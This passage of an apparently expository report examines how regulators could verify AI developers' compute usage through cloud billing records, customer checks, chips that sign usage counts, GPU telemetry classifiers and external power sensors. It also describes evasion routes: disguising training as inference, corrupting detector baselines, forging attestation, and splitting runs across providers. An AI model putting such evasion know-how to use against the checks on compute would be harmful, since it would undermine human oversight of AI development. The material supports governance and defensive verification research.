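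Their remedies are whistleblower schemes, direct inspections, and rules that keep providers independent of their customers, possibly backed by antitrust law. Governments could also license providers, and make the licence or the supply of advanced chips depend on honest records. Even without these measures, collusion carries some risk of detection. If a provider gives a regulator false hours but charges its customer for the true ones, the payments in both companies' accounts won't match the reported hours, and a financial auditor could notice. A developer that owns its chips makes no such payments, so a verifier has only the chipmaker's count and perhaps the electricity supplier's bills, and must otherwise rely on the audits Lifland proposes or on measurements from the hardware.

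An independent provider would still know little about what a job was for. Software that sorts jobs by their power and network patterns can help tell training from inference, but the provider cannot tell safety research from capabilities research without seeing the customer's code and data. Cloud records are therefore much better evidence for total chip-hours than for how the developer divided them among different kinds of work.

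### Work spread over several providers

A developer can also rent from several companies, each of which sees only the computing it supplies. To catch this, providers would have to keep records in the same format, and someone would have to total them for each customer. Heim and colleagues want a way for providers to exchange the data without exposing trade secrets, and warn that competition law may restrict the exchange.

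They also recommend watching the rate of use as well as the total. A customer with 40,000 chips at 34% utilisation would do only 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, well under the former American threshold of 10²⁶. If it moved the partly trained model to another provider, neither provider might record a total above the threshold. But at that rate the customer would pass 10²⁶ in 85 days, so the first provider has a reason to ask what the job is before the customer leaves.

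Heim and colleagues expect that developers would find it hard to split a training run among cloud providers to avoid a reporting threshold. If a new generation of models needs ten times the compute of the last, and the threshold sits just above the last, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each. In 2024 few companies could supply compute on that scale. This argument applies to a threshold on single large runs but helps little with a cap on research as a share of all compute, because a developer could exceed the cap through many small experiments and might need only one undisclosed provider to run them.

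Adding up the records works only if providers know who their customers are. Names, addresses and payment details are easier to falsify than billed hours, and a customer may rent through an intermediary. Banks face the same problem and investigate high-risk customers more closely, including who ultimately owns them. Heim and colleagues think similar checks would be manageable for AI because so few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model.

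### Customer checks and penalties in current rules

The United States has come closest to such a system through export controls. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the measure as proposed and never finalised. Until its revocation in 2025, Executive Order 14110 also required owners of computing clusters faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second (about 100,000 H100s) to report the clusters' locations.

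The export rule of November 2026 revives part of the idea for data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions by renting chips in third countries. Data centres that serve companies from countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must identify their end users, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Exporters must ask about those customers too. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says they should keep records of the data centre's customer checks, including who owns each customer, and that if a data centre doesn't provide enough information, they must resolve that warning sign before selling. The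 rule also covers access through intermediaries.

It only partly addresses splitting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that share work as a unified whole. A regulator would need some other way to add up what one customer rents from unconnected providers. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence.

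The rule controls the chips because American export law has not treated renting out computing power as an export. The Remote Access Security Act would change that. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January. As of mid-November, the Senate had not passed it.

Export law already allows civil fines of about $370,000 per violation or twice the value involved, whichever is greater, and prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to a guide for data-centre operators on Mondaq. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the month's rental in the invented example would cost $28.8 million, so a fine of twice its value would be $57.6 million. Regulators can also cut a company off from American chips, which could put a cloud provider out of business. These penalties apply to unauthorised exports and access, so a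 law on usage reports would need its own penalties for providers that falsify hours.

The EU's AI Act places the duty to notify on the company that provides the model. The closest thing to a cloud provider's record comes from EU energy law. According to Heim and colleagues, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy consumption, installed power and data traffic. At 1 kilowatt per chip, this requirement would apply to a site with only 500 chips. These figures could reveal a large data centre missing from a developer's report, but they cover a whole site and do not show how much compute each customer used.

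## The case for chips that sign their own usage

A developer that runs its own data centres has no cloud provider whose bills could be used to check its report. But its chips do all the work, and a chip can count its own operations. If the chip also signed the count with a secret key that the developer couldn't reach, the developer could pass the figure on but couldn't change it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out how this might work, drawing on a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

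### How a chip would sign a count

The chip needs a pair of keys, which are long, mathematically linked numbers. The private key stays inside the chip and is used to produce signatures, which anyone can check with the public key. Ideally the chip generates the pair itself, so that no copy of the private key exists elsewhere. A registry lists the public key with the name of the chip's owner before any measuring starts.

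A meter on the chip counts something that tracks the work, such as arithmetic operations, clock cycles or data moved to and from memory. A monotonic counter stores the running total. It can only go up, and it keeps its value when the power is off. Saving every operation to permanent memory would be slow and wear the memory out, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the total about once an hour, with a capacitor that stores enough charge for one last save if the power fails.

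At the end of the month, the verifier sends each chip a fresh random number. The chip signs that number together with its identity and its usage count. The random number proves that the answer is new. If anyone changes the count, the signature no longer matches.

In the running example of 100,000 chips at 40% utilisation, each chip does about 1.0 × 10²¹ FLOP in a month. The verifier subtracts last month's signed count from this month's for each chip, then adds up the differences to get 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the operator declared 30% utilisation, its report would be 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP too low, and the verifier could see this without knowing anything about the jobs. The verifier would also notice if a chip sent no count, provided that the chip's key was in the registry.

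Signed counts are much more precise than cloud providers' bills or power readings. They should also be cheap, because AI chips already contain performance counters and a few security circuits would probably add little to the high price of a leading chip. Signed counts reveal almost nothing about the model, since the verifier receives only a total, not the weights, data or code. O'Gara and colleagues think that tamper-resistant meters and a small separate module for cryptography might be enough. They warn, though, that a secure module will sign a false number if someone has corrupted the meter that feeds it.

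Even a true count doesn't show what the work was for.

### Shavit's fingerprints of the weights

The idea of having chips log their own activity for inspectors goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Shavit wanted governments to be able to check that nobody had used large numbers of AI chips for a training run that broke agreed rules. The proposal was meant to recover the model's history as well as the amount of computing used.

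A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so during training each chip holds a portion of the weights, the parameters that training adjusts. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software) interrupts the job at random moments and copies that portion to the operator's storage. It also computes a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that anyone with the data can calculate but nobody can reverse to recover the data. The chip either keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.

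Each chip produces fingerprints at random moments so that the operator can't prepare for them. The fingerprints are rare because pausing one chip can hold up all the others working on the same model. Shavit assumes one fingerprint per chip every ten days on average. Even at that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 10,000 fingerprints a day.

Inspectors visit a random sample of the chips. The sample size depends on how large a training run they want to catch. They match each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the developer must provide the portion of the weights that produces it, along with a "training transcript". The transcript contains the training data in order, the settings and a series of saved versions of the model.

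The developer at first hands over only hashes of the transcript. It opens the files themselves on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. There the verifier takes a saved version of the weights, W₁, repeats a short stretch of training and compares the result, W₂′, with the next version that the developer saved, W₂. The transcript passes if

‖W₂ − W₂′‖ < ε,

where the left side is the distance between the two sets of weights and ε is a small allowance for the random differences that arise even when the same code runs twice.

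The scheme works only if it is hard to invent a training history for a given set of weights. Those weights are millions or billions of numbers produced by a particular sequence of data and settings, and a false transcript of the training run would have to produce the same numbers. If the transcript is genuine, the verifier can use it to check the total compute, the kind of data and the training method.

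Shavit presents this more as a set of open problems than as a finished system. Nobody has proved that a developer couldn't construct a convincing false transcript, and researchers have fooled earlier tests of the same kind. One remedy is to make the developer commit to its data and settings before the run starts. That doesn't work well for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its training data during the run, and developers now spend far more on reinforcement learning than they did in 2023.

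Shavit also had no reliable way for firmware to tell neural network training from other work, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt, and the scheme could guarantee nothing about them. The operator would have to keep transcripts even for small experiments, because without a transcript an inspector can't tell whether a fingerprint came from a small run or a large one. That is a heavy burden if the rule concerns only the largest runs, but under a cap on all research the verifier would want those records anyway.

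### Recognising training from ordinary counters

Researchers have made more progress on identifying what kind of job a chip is running. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia's management software already provides: how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the data passing in each direction between the chip and the rest of the server. Taking these readings once a second doesn't measurably slow the work. A more detailed profiling tool that other researchers have used for a similar purpose adds at least 1,200% to the running time.

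Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200 data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training runs (421 of them disguised), 352 were inference and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation and video rendering. They cut the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features of each, including averages, variability and repeating patterns. They used these features to train a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that vote on whether the chip is training a model.

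The classifier correctly classified 98.2% of the windows from runs it had not seen. It recognised 98.9% of the training and had a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. The rhythms matter because totals do not always distinguish training from inference. In a separate test, 101 of 286 inference set-ups had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range for training.

If the false-alarm rate held for the 45 million chip-hours of inference in the running example, the classifier would wrongly flag about 1.4 million chip-hours as training, nearly half the size of that month's residual. The operator might be able to explain most of them at once if they came from a few unusual jobs.

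Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier against deception over five rounds, alternately disguising training jobs and retraining the classifier. They tested each of 20 families of disguise on a classifier trained only on the others. Accuracy averaged 95.2% across the families that did not exploit knowledge of the classifier, and was 59% for the hardest of these. In the last round, the evader could study the classifier's inner workings, and detection of unfamiliar disguises fell to between 43% and 87%. After training on examples of those disguises, the classifier caught all of them.

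Rahman and Tajdari compare the last round to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its software. But they released their classifier publicly, so a regulator that adopted it unchanged would give every developer that advantage. The regulator would have to train its own version and keep it secret, much as banks do with their fraud filters.

The experiments were small by industry standards, with no more than eight chips per server. The inference runs did not include a chatbot serving many users at once, which is much of what a large operator's chips do. Disguised jobs were easier to catch when they ran on several chips, with detection rates of at least 99.6%, because the chips had to exchange data. This is encouraging for detecting frontier training runs on thousands of chips, but nobody has tested detection at that scale.

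Recognising training also doesn't show how much compute went to research, because some research uses inference, such as when an AI agent designs an experiment or a model writes training data for its successor. A verifier enforcing a cap on research would still need job logs or customer bills to distinguish this inference from paid use.

### What current chips can certify

Rahman and Tajdari assume that the readings are true. If a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider can often take the readings itself, where the developer can't alter them. But an operator that owns its chips controls the software that reports the readings, and could make it report any numbers. A claim that chips "can report their own usage" may therefore rest on much weaker evidence than it seems to.

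| What the chip has | What a verifier learns from it | Current Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|
| A usage counter | What the chip's software reports | Yes, on every model since the Pascal generation of 2016 |
| A usage counter the operator can't alter | That the count is true | No: users can reset ordinary performance counters |
| A signature from the chip's own key | Which chip made the statement | Yes on recent data-centre chips, but for configuration and not usage |

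Signatures are the most mature of these. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how Nvidia gives each chip a unique secret by permanently burning tiny links, called fuses, at the factory. The chip combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs its attestation report, which identifies the chip's firmware and driver. A chain of certificates links that key to Nvidia. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that the server's main processor can add a signed measurement of the software it loaded at launch. A remote customer can therefore check what the machine is running before sending it data.

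Nvidia developed these features for confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data secret from the company that owns the machine. The features have improved quickly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 left its main memory and the links between chips unencrypted, and that the next generation encrypts both. But a usage report needs a signed record of how much computation the chip did after launch, and even Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software doesn't provide one.

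To close the gap, a chip would need a protected path from its counters to its signing key. Rahman and Tajdari would also require proof that the operator had not replaced the monitoring software with a less strict version.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that a signature doesn't show where the chip is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers could divert a connection so that a customer checked a genuine machine while sending its data to another. Location matters more for confirming that a particular building contains the chips its owner declared than for checking a monthly total, because each chip's count covers its own usage wherever it is.

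### How far to trust the silicon

Confidential computing assumes an honest customer and a possibly dishonest machine owner. Verification also assumes that the owner may be dishonest, but it gives the owner a much stronger reason to attack the chip and months of private access to do so. O'Gara and colleagues say that existing hardware protections were not designed for this threat.

Recent attacks give reason to doubt the security of chips that sign their own usage. The Hacker News (2025) reported that researchers had extracted secret signing keys from fully updated Intel and AMD servers, and could use them to undermine Nvidia's protections as well. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that obtained the root secret behind the attestation keys of an older generation of AMD server processors. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass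 hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reported that researchers at ETH Zurich had forged attestation reports on AMD processors, and that AMD had responded with firmware updates. In 2026, TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* reported that a researcher had written to supposedly locked fuses on the die used in Nvidia's A100, a flaw that Nvidia can do little about in cards already sold.

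Chips don't yet sign usage counts, so none of these attacks falsified one. Most targeted the server's main processor, though Nvidia's confidential computing also relies on that processor. The fuse attack restored memory and computing power that Nvidia had disabled, and TechRadar does not report that it exposed signing keys. Even so, a verifier would be unwise to treat a valid signature as conclusive when the party being checked owns the machine.

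The weaknesses matter more if an operator can easily repeat an attack on many chips. To secretly double the 3.6 million chip-hours it was allowed for restricted research, the operator in the running example would have to falsify the counts of 5,000 chips running all month. Physically tampering with each chip would be slow, involve many people and probably leave marks. A software attack could spread across thousands of chips with little extra work. But software flaws are usually easier to fix than flaws in the silicon, which can last as long as the chip.

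### Making tampering visible

Shavit assumes an operator that will cheat only if it can still appear compliant. Against such an operator, it may be enough for a break-in to leave evidence, even if the chip can't prevent one. O'Gara and colleagues describe enclosures that derive a key from tiny manufacturing irregularities, so that opening an enclosure destroys its key. Engineers have mostly built such protections for small, cool devices like smart cards, but an AI chip gives off hundreds of watts of heat, which the enclosure must let out without creating a way in. False alarms would also be a problem. If one enclosure in 10,000 wrongly disabled its chip each month, the operator in the example would lose ten chips a month, and each loss could interrupt a large job.

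Shavit's scheme includes physical inspection to detect tampering with chips. He accepts that an owner with unlimited access can defeat a chip's attestation, but expects most such attacks to cause damage that the owner can't hide. Inspectors could visit the data centre, or the operator could remove the storage drives and send the servers to a neutral site. Finding one altered chip would be enough to expose the operator. A software attack might leave nothing for inspectors to find, so the verifier would also have to insist on current firmware.

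The verifier may distrust the chipmaker as well as the operator, particularly if those two are in the same country and the verifier is in another. Open designs help because outsiders can search them for hidden back doors. Google's OpenTitan project has published the design of a "root of trust", the small circuit on which a chip's other security checks depend, and by 2023 Nvidia, AMD and other companies had agreed to adopt a similar design called Caliptra. Outsiders can't tell from a published design whether the factory followed it, so Shavit also wants governments to monitor the supply chain.

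A chip that accepts only signed firmware normally trusts one signer, its manufacturer. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the chip could instead reject any change to its monitoring system that several countries had not agreed to. With the signing keys shared in this way, no single party, including the chipmaker, could later make the system undercount usage or use it to spy.

They have the second danger in mind because of the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a back door for government access to voice messages. Privacy concerns and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use. Shared control of updates might reassure companies that remember Clipper, but wouldn't help if an operator extracted a chip's private key.

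O'Gara and colleagues estimate that significant changes to chip design could take several years to reach production, and manufacturers would keep selling chips without them in the meantime. They assume that an AI chip stays in service for about three years, so the older chips would gradually go out of use. Firmware updates could come sooner but would protect less well against a chip's owner.

Until then, a verifier would have to compare the unsigned counters with instruments the operator does not control. Rahman and Tajdari tried a simple version of this with a smart plug on a desktop computer. During ordinary jobs, wall power rose almost watt for watt with the chip's own reading. During several kinds of disguised training, the rest of the computer drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 for ordinary AI and scientific work, and the chip's counters registered none of the difference.

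## The case for sensors the operator does not control

A power meter on the cable that feeds a server measures the electricity its chips draw, whatever the operator's software reports. If the verifier owns the meter and seals it, the operator can change the reading only by changing the current in the cable. Technicians could fit meters to existing data centres, including those whose chips have no trustworthy counters, whereas signed usage counts need new chips or at least new firmware. Baker and colleagues therefore treat such off-chip sensors as a separate layer of verification.

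The verifier has to decide where to put the power sensors. A few standard electricity meters could cover a whole data centre, but they would also register the cooling, the network and the ordinary processors, whose power use the verifier would have to estimate and subtract. Measuring each AI chip separately avoids the error in those estimates, but it may mean redesigning the servers to fit thousands of small sensors between chips and power supplies. Meters on the units that distribute power to each server are a compromise.

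Inspectors would also have to confirm that all electricity reaching the chips passes through the meters, and rely on cameras and tamper-evident seals between visits. The operator needs some protection because a detailed power reading might reveal trade secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a procedure from nuclear inspections, in which inspectors would read the logs on site under the operator's supervision, and the operator could examine a random sample of the devices to make sure they record nothing else.

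### Three ways to use the readings

A power meter measures watts, but operators declare their compute usage in FLOP or chip-hours. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to relate the two for compute accounting. All three assume that the verifier has already confirmed the declared work, for example by re-running samples of it.

The simplest uses the sensors only to count how many hours each chip was active. The verifier then calculates how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken:

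chip-hours explained = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed model utilisation).

In the running example, each chip has a peak of 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour. A declared training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 5.6 million chip-hours at 50% utilisation and 6.9 million at 40%. If the verifier assumes 50% and an honest operator achieved 40%, about 1.4 million chip-hours of real training end up in the residual. If the verifier assumes 40% and the operator achieved 50%, the verifier counts about 1.4 million chip-hours as explained when the chips were free to do something else.

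Baker and colleagues would assume high utilisation, so that errors cause false alarms rather than missed violations, and would offer honest operators technical help to reach the assumed level. That level has to suit the particular computing job, because utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%.

Another way is to estimate from the power readings how many operations the chips performed, and to limit how many they may perform for each operation the model needs:

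hardware operations explained = declared model operations × allowed ratio.

In inference, the ratio of operations performed to operations required is normally 1, because the chips don't repeat any. Training often has a higher ratio because of recomputation. In Scher and Thiergart's example the ratio was 1.5, so an allowed ratio of 1 would leave a third of the operations unexplained. The rules could forbid recomputation, but this would make training substantially less efficient. Converting power readings into operation counts is a bigger difficulty, since the energy per operation depends on the job, the clock speed and even the cooling.

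The last way is to compare the pattern of the readings over time with the pattern the declared job should produce. An hour counts as explained only if the two match. The verifier could learn the expected pattern by running the job on similar machines of its own. The comparison works only if different jobs have recognisable patterns, and if an operator can't easily produce the pattern of one job while running another.

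Four preprints from autumn 2026, by overlapping groups of researchers, test these ideas. Three cover what kind of work is running, and the fourth covers how much.

### Recognising training on one chip

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the cables that supply power to a single Nvidia H200. The probe is a loop that senses the magnetic field of a changing current without touching the wire. It took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. They made 930 recordings in total, covering 17 open-weight language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, during inference and three forms of training, and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip.

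Training left a distinctive trace because power dips briefly at the end of each step. The dip occurs during the optimiser update, which applies the changes worked out in the forward and backward passes. The update mostly moves data to and from memory and does little arithmetic, so it draws less power. Inference has no backward pass or update. Gargiulo and Kulp trained a random forest on 30 features of each recording, most of which described how the current fluctuated at different frequencies. The classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

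They then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. They tested the detector on each disguise after training it only on the other three, to imitate a verifier who had not anticipated that disguise. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and an estimated 48% to 88% under the hardest. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip during the optimiser update raised that to at least 98%. Rahman and Tajdari's detector caught 43% under a similar disguise, its hardest case, and an operator could also feed it false readings. An operator has to change how the work runs to defeat an outside probe, and in these tests that made training much slower.

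The detector may not transfer well to other jobs. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published versions on recordings of a much smaller model, also on an H200. The version trained on disguises labelled every recording of prefill, the stage of inference when a model reads the user's prompt, as training. The version trained without disguises made that mistake only 2.4% of the time, but missed one of the disguised training runs entirely. Differences in measuring equipment may explain some of these errors. Still, every chatbot performs prefill, and a verifier could not have known in advance how each version would fail.

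### Comparing a chip with its own declared work

Kimpson tested an alternative that Scher and Thiergart had proposed. The verifier first records the chip's current during each kind of work the operator has declared, then raises an alarm whenever the current looks unlike those recordings. This signature check doesn't look for training, so it needs no examples of training or of the ways an operator might disguise it. Because the recordings come from the monitored chip, the check also doesn't have to generalize from one machine to another.

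The check uses an isolation forest, which makes random cuts through a set of data until each point stands alone. An unusual point takes fewer cuts to separate, so it gets a higher score. Kimpson fitted the forest to recordings of an idle chip, of prefill, and of decoding, the stage in which a model writes its answer. Kimpson then used a separate set of recordings of declared work to set the threshold at the score that only 5% of them exceeded. Every second, the monitor scored the last five seconds of current, and it raised an alarm when three of five consecutive scores were over the threshold.

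Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a model with 168 million parameters. On the test day, training episodes lasting between five seconds and four minutes interrupted the declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that Kimpson could score, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began. Kimpson counted these as detected, provided the monitor had flagged little between episodes, and left them out of the median.

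The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and ran inference for less than half an hour. The alarm came during idle time. There were none during inference, but that period was so short that the true rate could still be as high as 6.3 an hour. At one false alarm per 8.35 idle hours, the 4 million idle chip-hours in the running example would produce about 480,000 a month. A verifier would probably have to ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when many chips raised one together.

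The recordings of declared work are the weak point. If inspectors forget to record one kind of work, the mistake is obvious. For example, when Kimpson fitted the check and set its threshold using decoding alone, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle. Training mixed into the recordings does more harm because nothing looks wrong. In one test, when training made up about 5% of the recordings that set the threshold, detection of the best-disguised run fell from 100% to zero, while declared work raised fewer alarms than before.

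Kimpson therefore wants inspectors to witness the recordings and to spread them over several days. When the recordings came from a single session, the check flagged 29% of honest decoding on other days. Inspectors should also occasionally have the chip run known training to confirm that the check still works. This test job has to resemble the disguised training a cheat would run, because the check still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training even with the corrupted threshold.

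An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. During undeclared non-AI work the alarm was on 99.8% of the time, and higher scores did not mean that training was more likely. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry and proves nothing by itself. An operator that serves dozens of models to millions of users would have to record far more kinds of work than the three in this experiment. Kimpson did not measure how well the check works as that number grows, and did not include the disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp had the most difficulty with.

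### Watching a whole site

A probe for each of 100,000 chips would be a large installation. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether a single slow meter at the entrance to a site could detect a training run. The study uses simulations because companies don't publish detailed power readings for whole sites. The training part of the model comes from earlier work on how data centres affect the electricity grid. The researchers built the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real measurements.

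A large training run makes the whole site's power draw rise and fall, usually about once a second, as thousands of chips compute at high power and then exchange results at lower power. Inference for many users has no common cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times. But the frequency of the training cycle drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down, so a detector that looks for one fixed frequency loses track of it.

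Kimpson and colleagues solved this with a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. Their detector divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies, between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It then searches for the path through the frames with the highest score:

score = (total contrast along the path − number of frequency steps it takes) ÷ number of frames.

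Contrast is the logarithm of how far a frequency stands above the median for its frame. A training run whose frequency drifts slowly scores well because it keeps high contrast and takes few steps between frequencies. In random noise, the frequency with the highest contrast jumps around from frame to frame, and those steps cancel most of the gain from contrast.

The test compared a site whose main job was training with one whose main job was inference, with the same mix of eight smaller training jobs added to both. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector caught at least 96% of the five-minute windows with undisguised training, even when the rhythm drifted widely. That is within four percentage points of the theoretical best. The fixed-frequency method's detection rate fell from 98% to 23% once the drift became moderate. The detector needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no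 more than half a second.

In simulations of eight types of disguise, the detector still caught at least 95% of windows at 43 of the 46 settings. The strongest disguise, a variant tested afterwards, hid 73% of windows.

A training run lasts much longer than five minutes, though, and the verifier can combine the evidence. For each window, let p be the share of training-free windows that score at least as high. The evidence from that window is

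1 ÷ (2√p),

and the verifier multiplies these values together until the product passes 1,000. A score that only 1% of training-free windows would match contributes a factor of 5, so five such windows in a row would set off the alarm. An average window, with p at one half, contributes 0.7 and lowers the product. If the windows are independent, a site without a hidden run has less than a one in 1,000 chance of ever setting off the alarm, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days without such a run, there were three false alarms.

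With this rule, the detector caught 44% of runs under the strongest disguise within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. More time would have helped it catch few of the rest, because in almost all of them the evidence did not grow on average.

The strongest disguise also made training less efficient. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a 30-million-parameter model, the disguised run needed 93% more compute to reach the same result, or 81% more after they tuned the settings. Another disguise needed 267% more, and the detector caught every such run within six hours. If the 93% held for large models, a hidden run that would normally take 3 million chip-hours would take 5.8 million. That is nearly twice the residual in the running example, so the accounts would be more likely to expose the run. The figure may not hold, since frontier models are thousands of times larger.

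A regular rhythm in a site's power draw doesn't prove that the site is training a model. Some inference, such as processing a large batch of documents, is regular enough to look similar, and so is some power-management hardware. The simulations also left out equipment that stores energy and smooths the power draw, which operators may install to help the grid. Kimpson and colleagues would address this by placing a meter between that equipment and the chips.

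The more important limitation for usage reports is that many sites train models openly. The detector is useful at a site that claims to do only inference, but declared training would also set off the alarm, and the verifier would then need to know how large the training run was.

### How much hidden work a power total allows

Every operation uses some energy, so the total energy a chip consumes should limit how much work it can have done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how strict that limit is if the operator can arrange the work in whatever way suits it best.

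The energy a chip uses over some period is

E = r_d C_d + r_h C_h + E₀,

where C_d is the number of declared operations, C_h is the number of hidden ones, r_d and r_h are the average energy per operation of each, and E₀ is the overhead, which the chip uses whether or not it computes. The verifier measures only E. It can object only if E is more than an honest operator could have used, which is the declared work at its highest plausible cost plus the highest plausible overhead.

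But the declared work may really have cost much less than that. The difference is energy that hidden work could use without raising an alarm. Dividing it by the least energy a hidden operation could take, r_h,min, gives the most hidden work the energy total allows:

C_h ≤ [(r_d,max − r_d,min) C_d + ΔE₀] ÷ r_h,min,

where ΔE₀ is the range of possible overhead. To express this as a share of the chip's capacity, divide both sides by C_max, the most operations it could have done in the declared number format, and write h for the declared utilisation, C_d ÷ C_max:

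energy limit = h (r_d,max − r_d,min) ÷ r_h,min + ΔE₀ ÷ (r_h,min C_max).

The chip also needs time to do the hidden work. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the period, which leaves 1 − h. If hidden operations can run γ times as fast as declared ones, the

time limit = (1 − h) γ.

The bound, β, is the smaller of the two limits. Declaring more work loosens the energy limit, because a larger total leaves more room for error, but tightens the time limit.

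Kimpson and colleagues measured the quantities in the formula on Nvidia A100 chips. The energy per operation varied about 25-fold overall, mainly because of the number format: a 32-bit operation takes far more energy than an 8-bit one. They therefore assumed that the verifier had separately confirmed the declared format, 16-bit. That still left a range from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly because switching different data values through the same circuits takes different amounts of energy. Hidden 8-bit operations took as little as 0.51 picojoules and could run at twice the 16-bit speed. The overhead could vary by 41 watts. With these figures,

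energy limit = 2.14 h + 0.26, and time limit = 2 (1 − h).

The two are equal, at 1.16, when the declared utilisation is 42%. So in the worst case, a power total can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most the chip could have done in its declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because 8-bit operations are faster than operations in the declared format.

The figure of 1.16 is an upper bound that perhaps no real job could reach, because it assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all use as little energy as possible. Kimpson and colleagues also built pairs of real runs, one with hidden work and one without, that used the same total energy. The most they hid was 0.41 of the chip's capacity, so the true worst case for the A100 lies between 0.41 and 1.16. Across the running example's 100,000 chips, a share of 0.41 would be about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month, more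 than ten times the European threshold. This is only an illustration, because the example's chips are a newer type and nobody has yet worked out the bound for a site with many chips.

A verifier with more information can do better, as the calculated bounds show. Each row keeps the conditions above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Largest hidden share of capacity (β) |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 |
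| Energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as real AI computation | 0.071 |
| Overhead is that of a chip already in use, not a cold one | 0.059 |

By re-running the declared work, the verifier can estimate how much energy it should have used, so an honest operator no longer needs such a wide allowance. This helps only if the verifier also knows the operator's clock speed, because faster clocks generally need a higher voltage, which increases the energy used per operation. If the clock speed is unknown, the bound stays near 1. No method of measuring clock speed from outside is ready for use, though an antenna beside the servers might eventually work.

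The large drop from 0.34 to 0.071 comes from an assumption about what a cheat would want to compute. The hidden operations that used the least energy in the experiments were multiplications by zero, which are useless. When Kimpson and colleagues measured a layer of a real language model processing real text, each operation took at least 2.53 picojoules, five times as much as a multiplication by zero. Using that figure in the formula would lower the bound from 1.16 to about 0.40, even without re-running any declared work. However, they measured only two versions of this layer and do not claim that all useful computing takes as much energy per operation.

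Even the strictest figure, 0.059, would allow 1.5 × 10²⁵ hidden FLOP a month if it applied to every chip in the running example. That is one and a half times the European threshold. The bound would probably be looser in practice. Kimpson and colleagues took their readings from the chip's own energy counter, which was acceptable in a laboratory where nobody was trying to cheat. A meter outside the server would also measure power-supply losses and some of the cooling, which would make the overhead more uncertain.

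### Why patterns are easier than totals

A meter can catch nearly all hidden training but can't rule out hidden work as large as the chip's whole capacity, because detecting hidden work and bounding its size depend on different properties of the readings. The detectors use the timing of the fluctuations and ignore their overall size, so the site detector would give exactly the same score if every reading doubled. The bound on hidden work depends entirely on the total energy, and the same number of joules can support very different numbers of operations.

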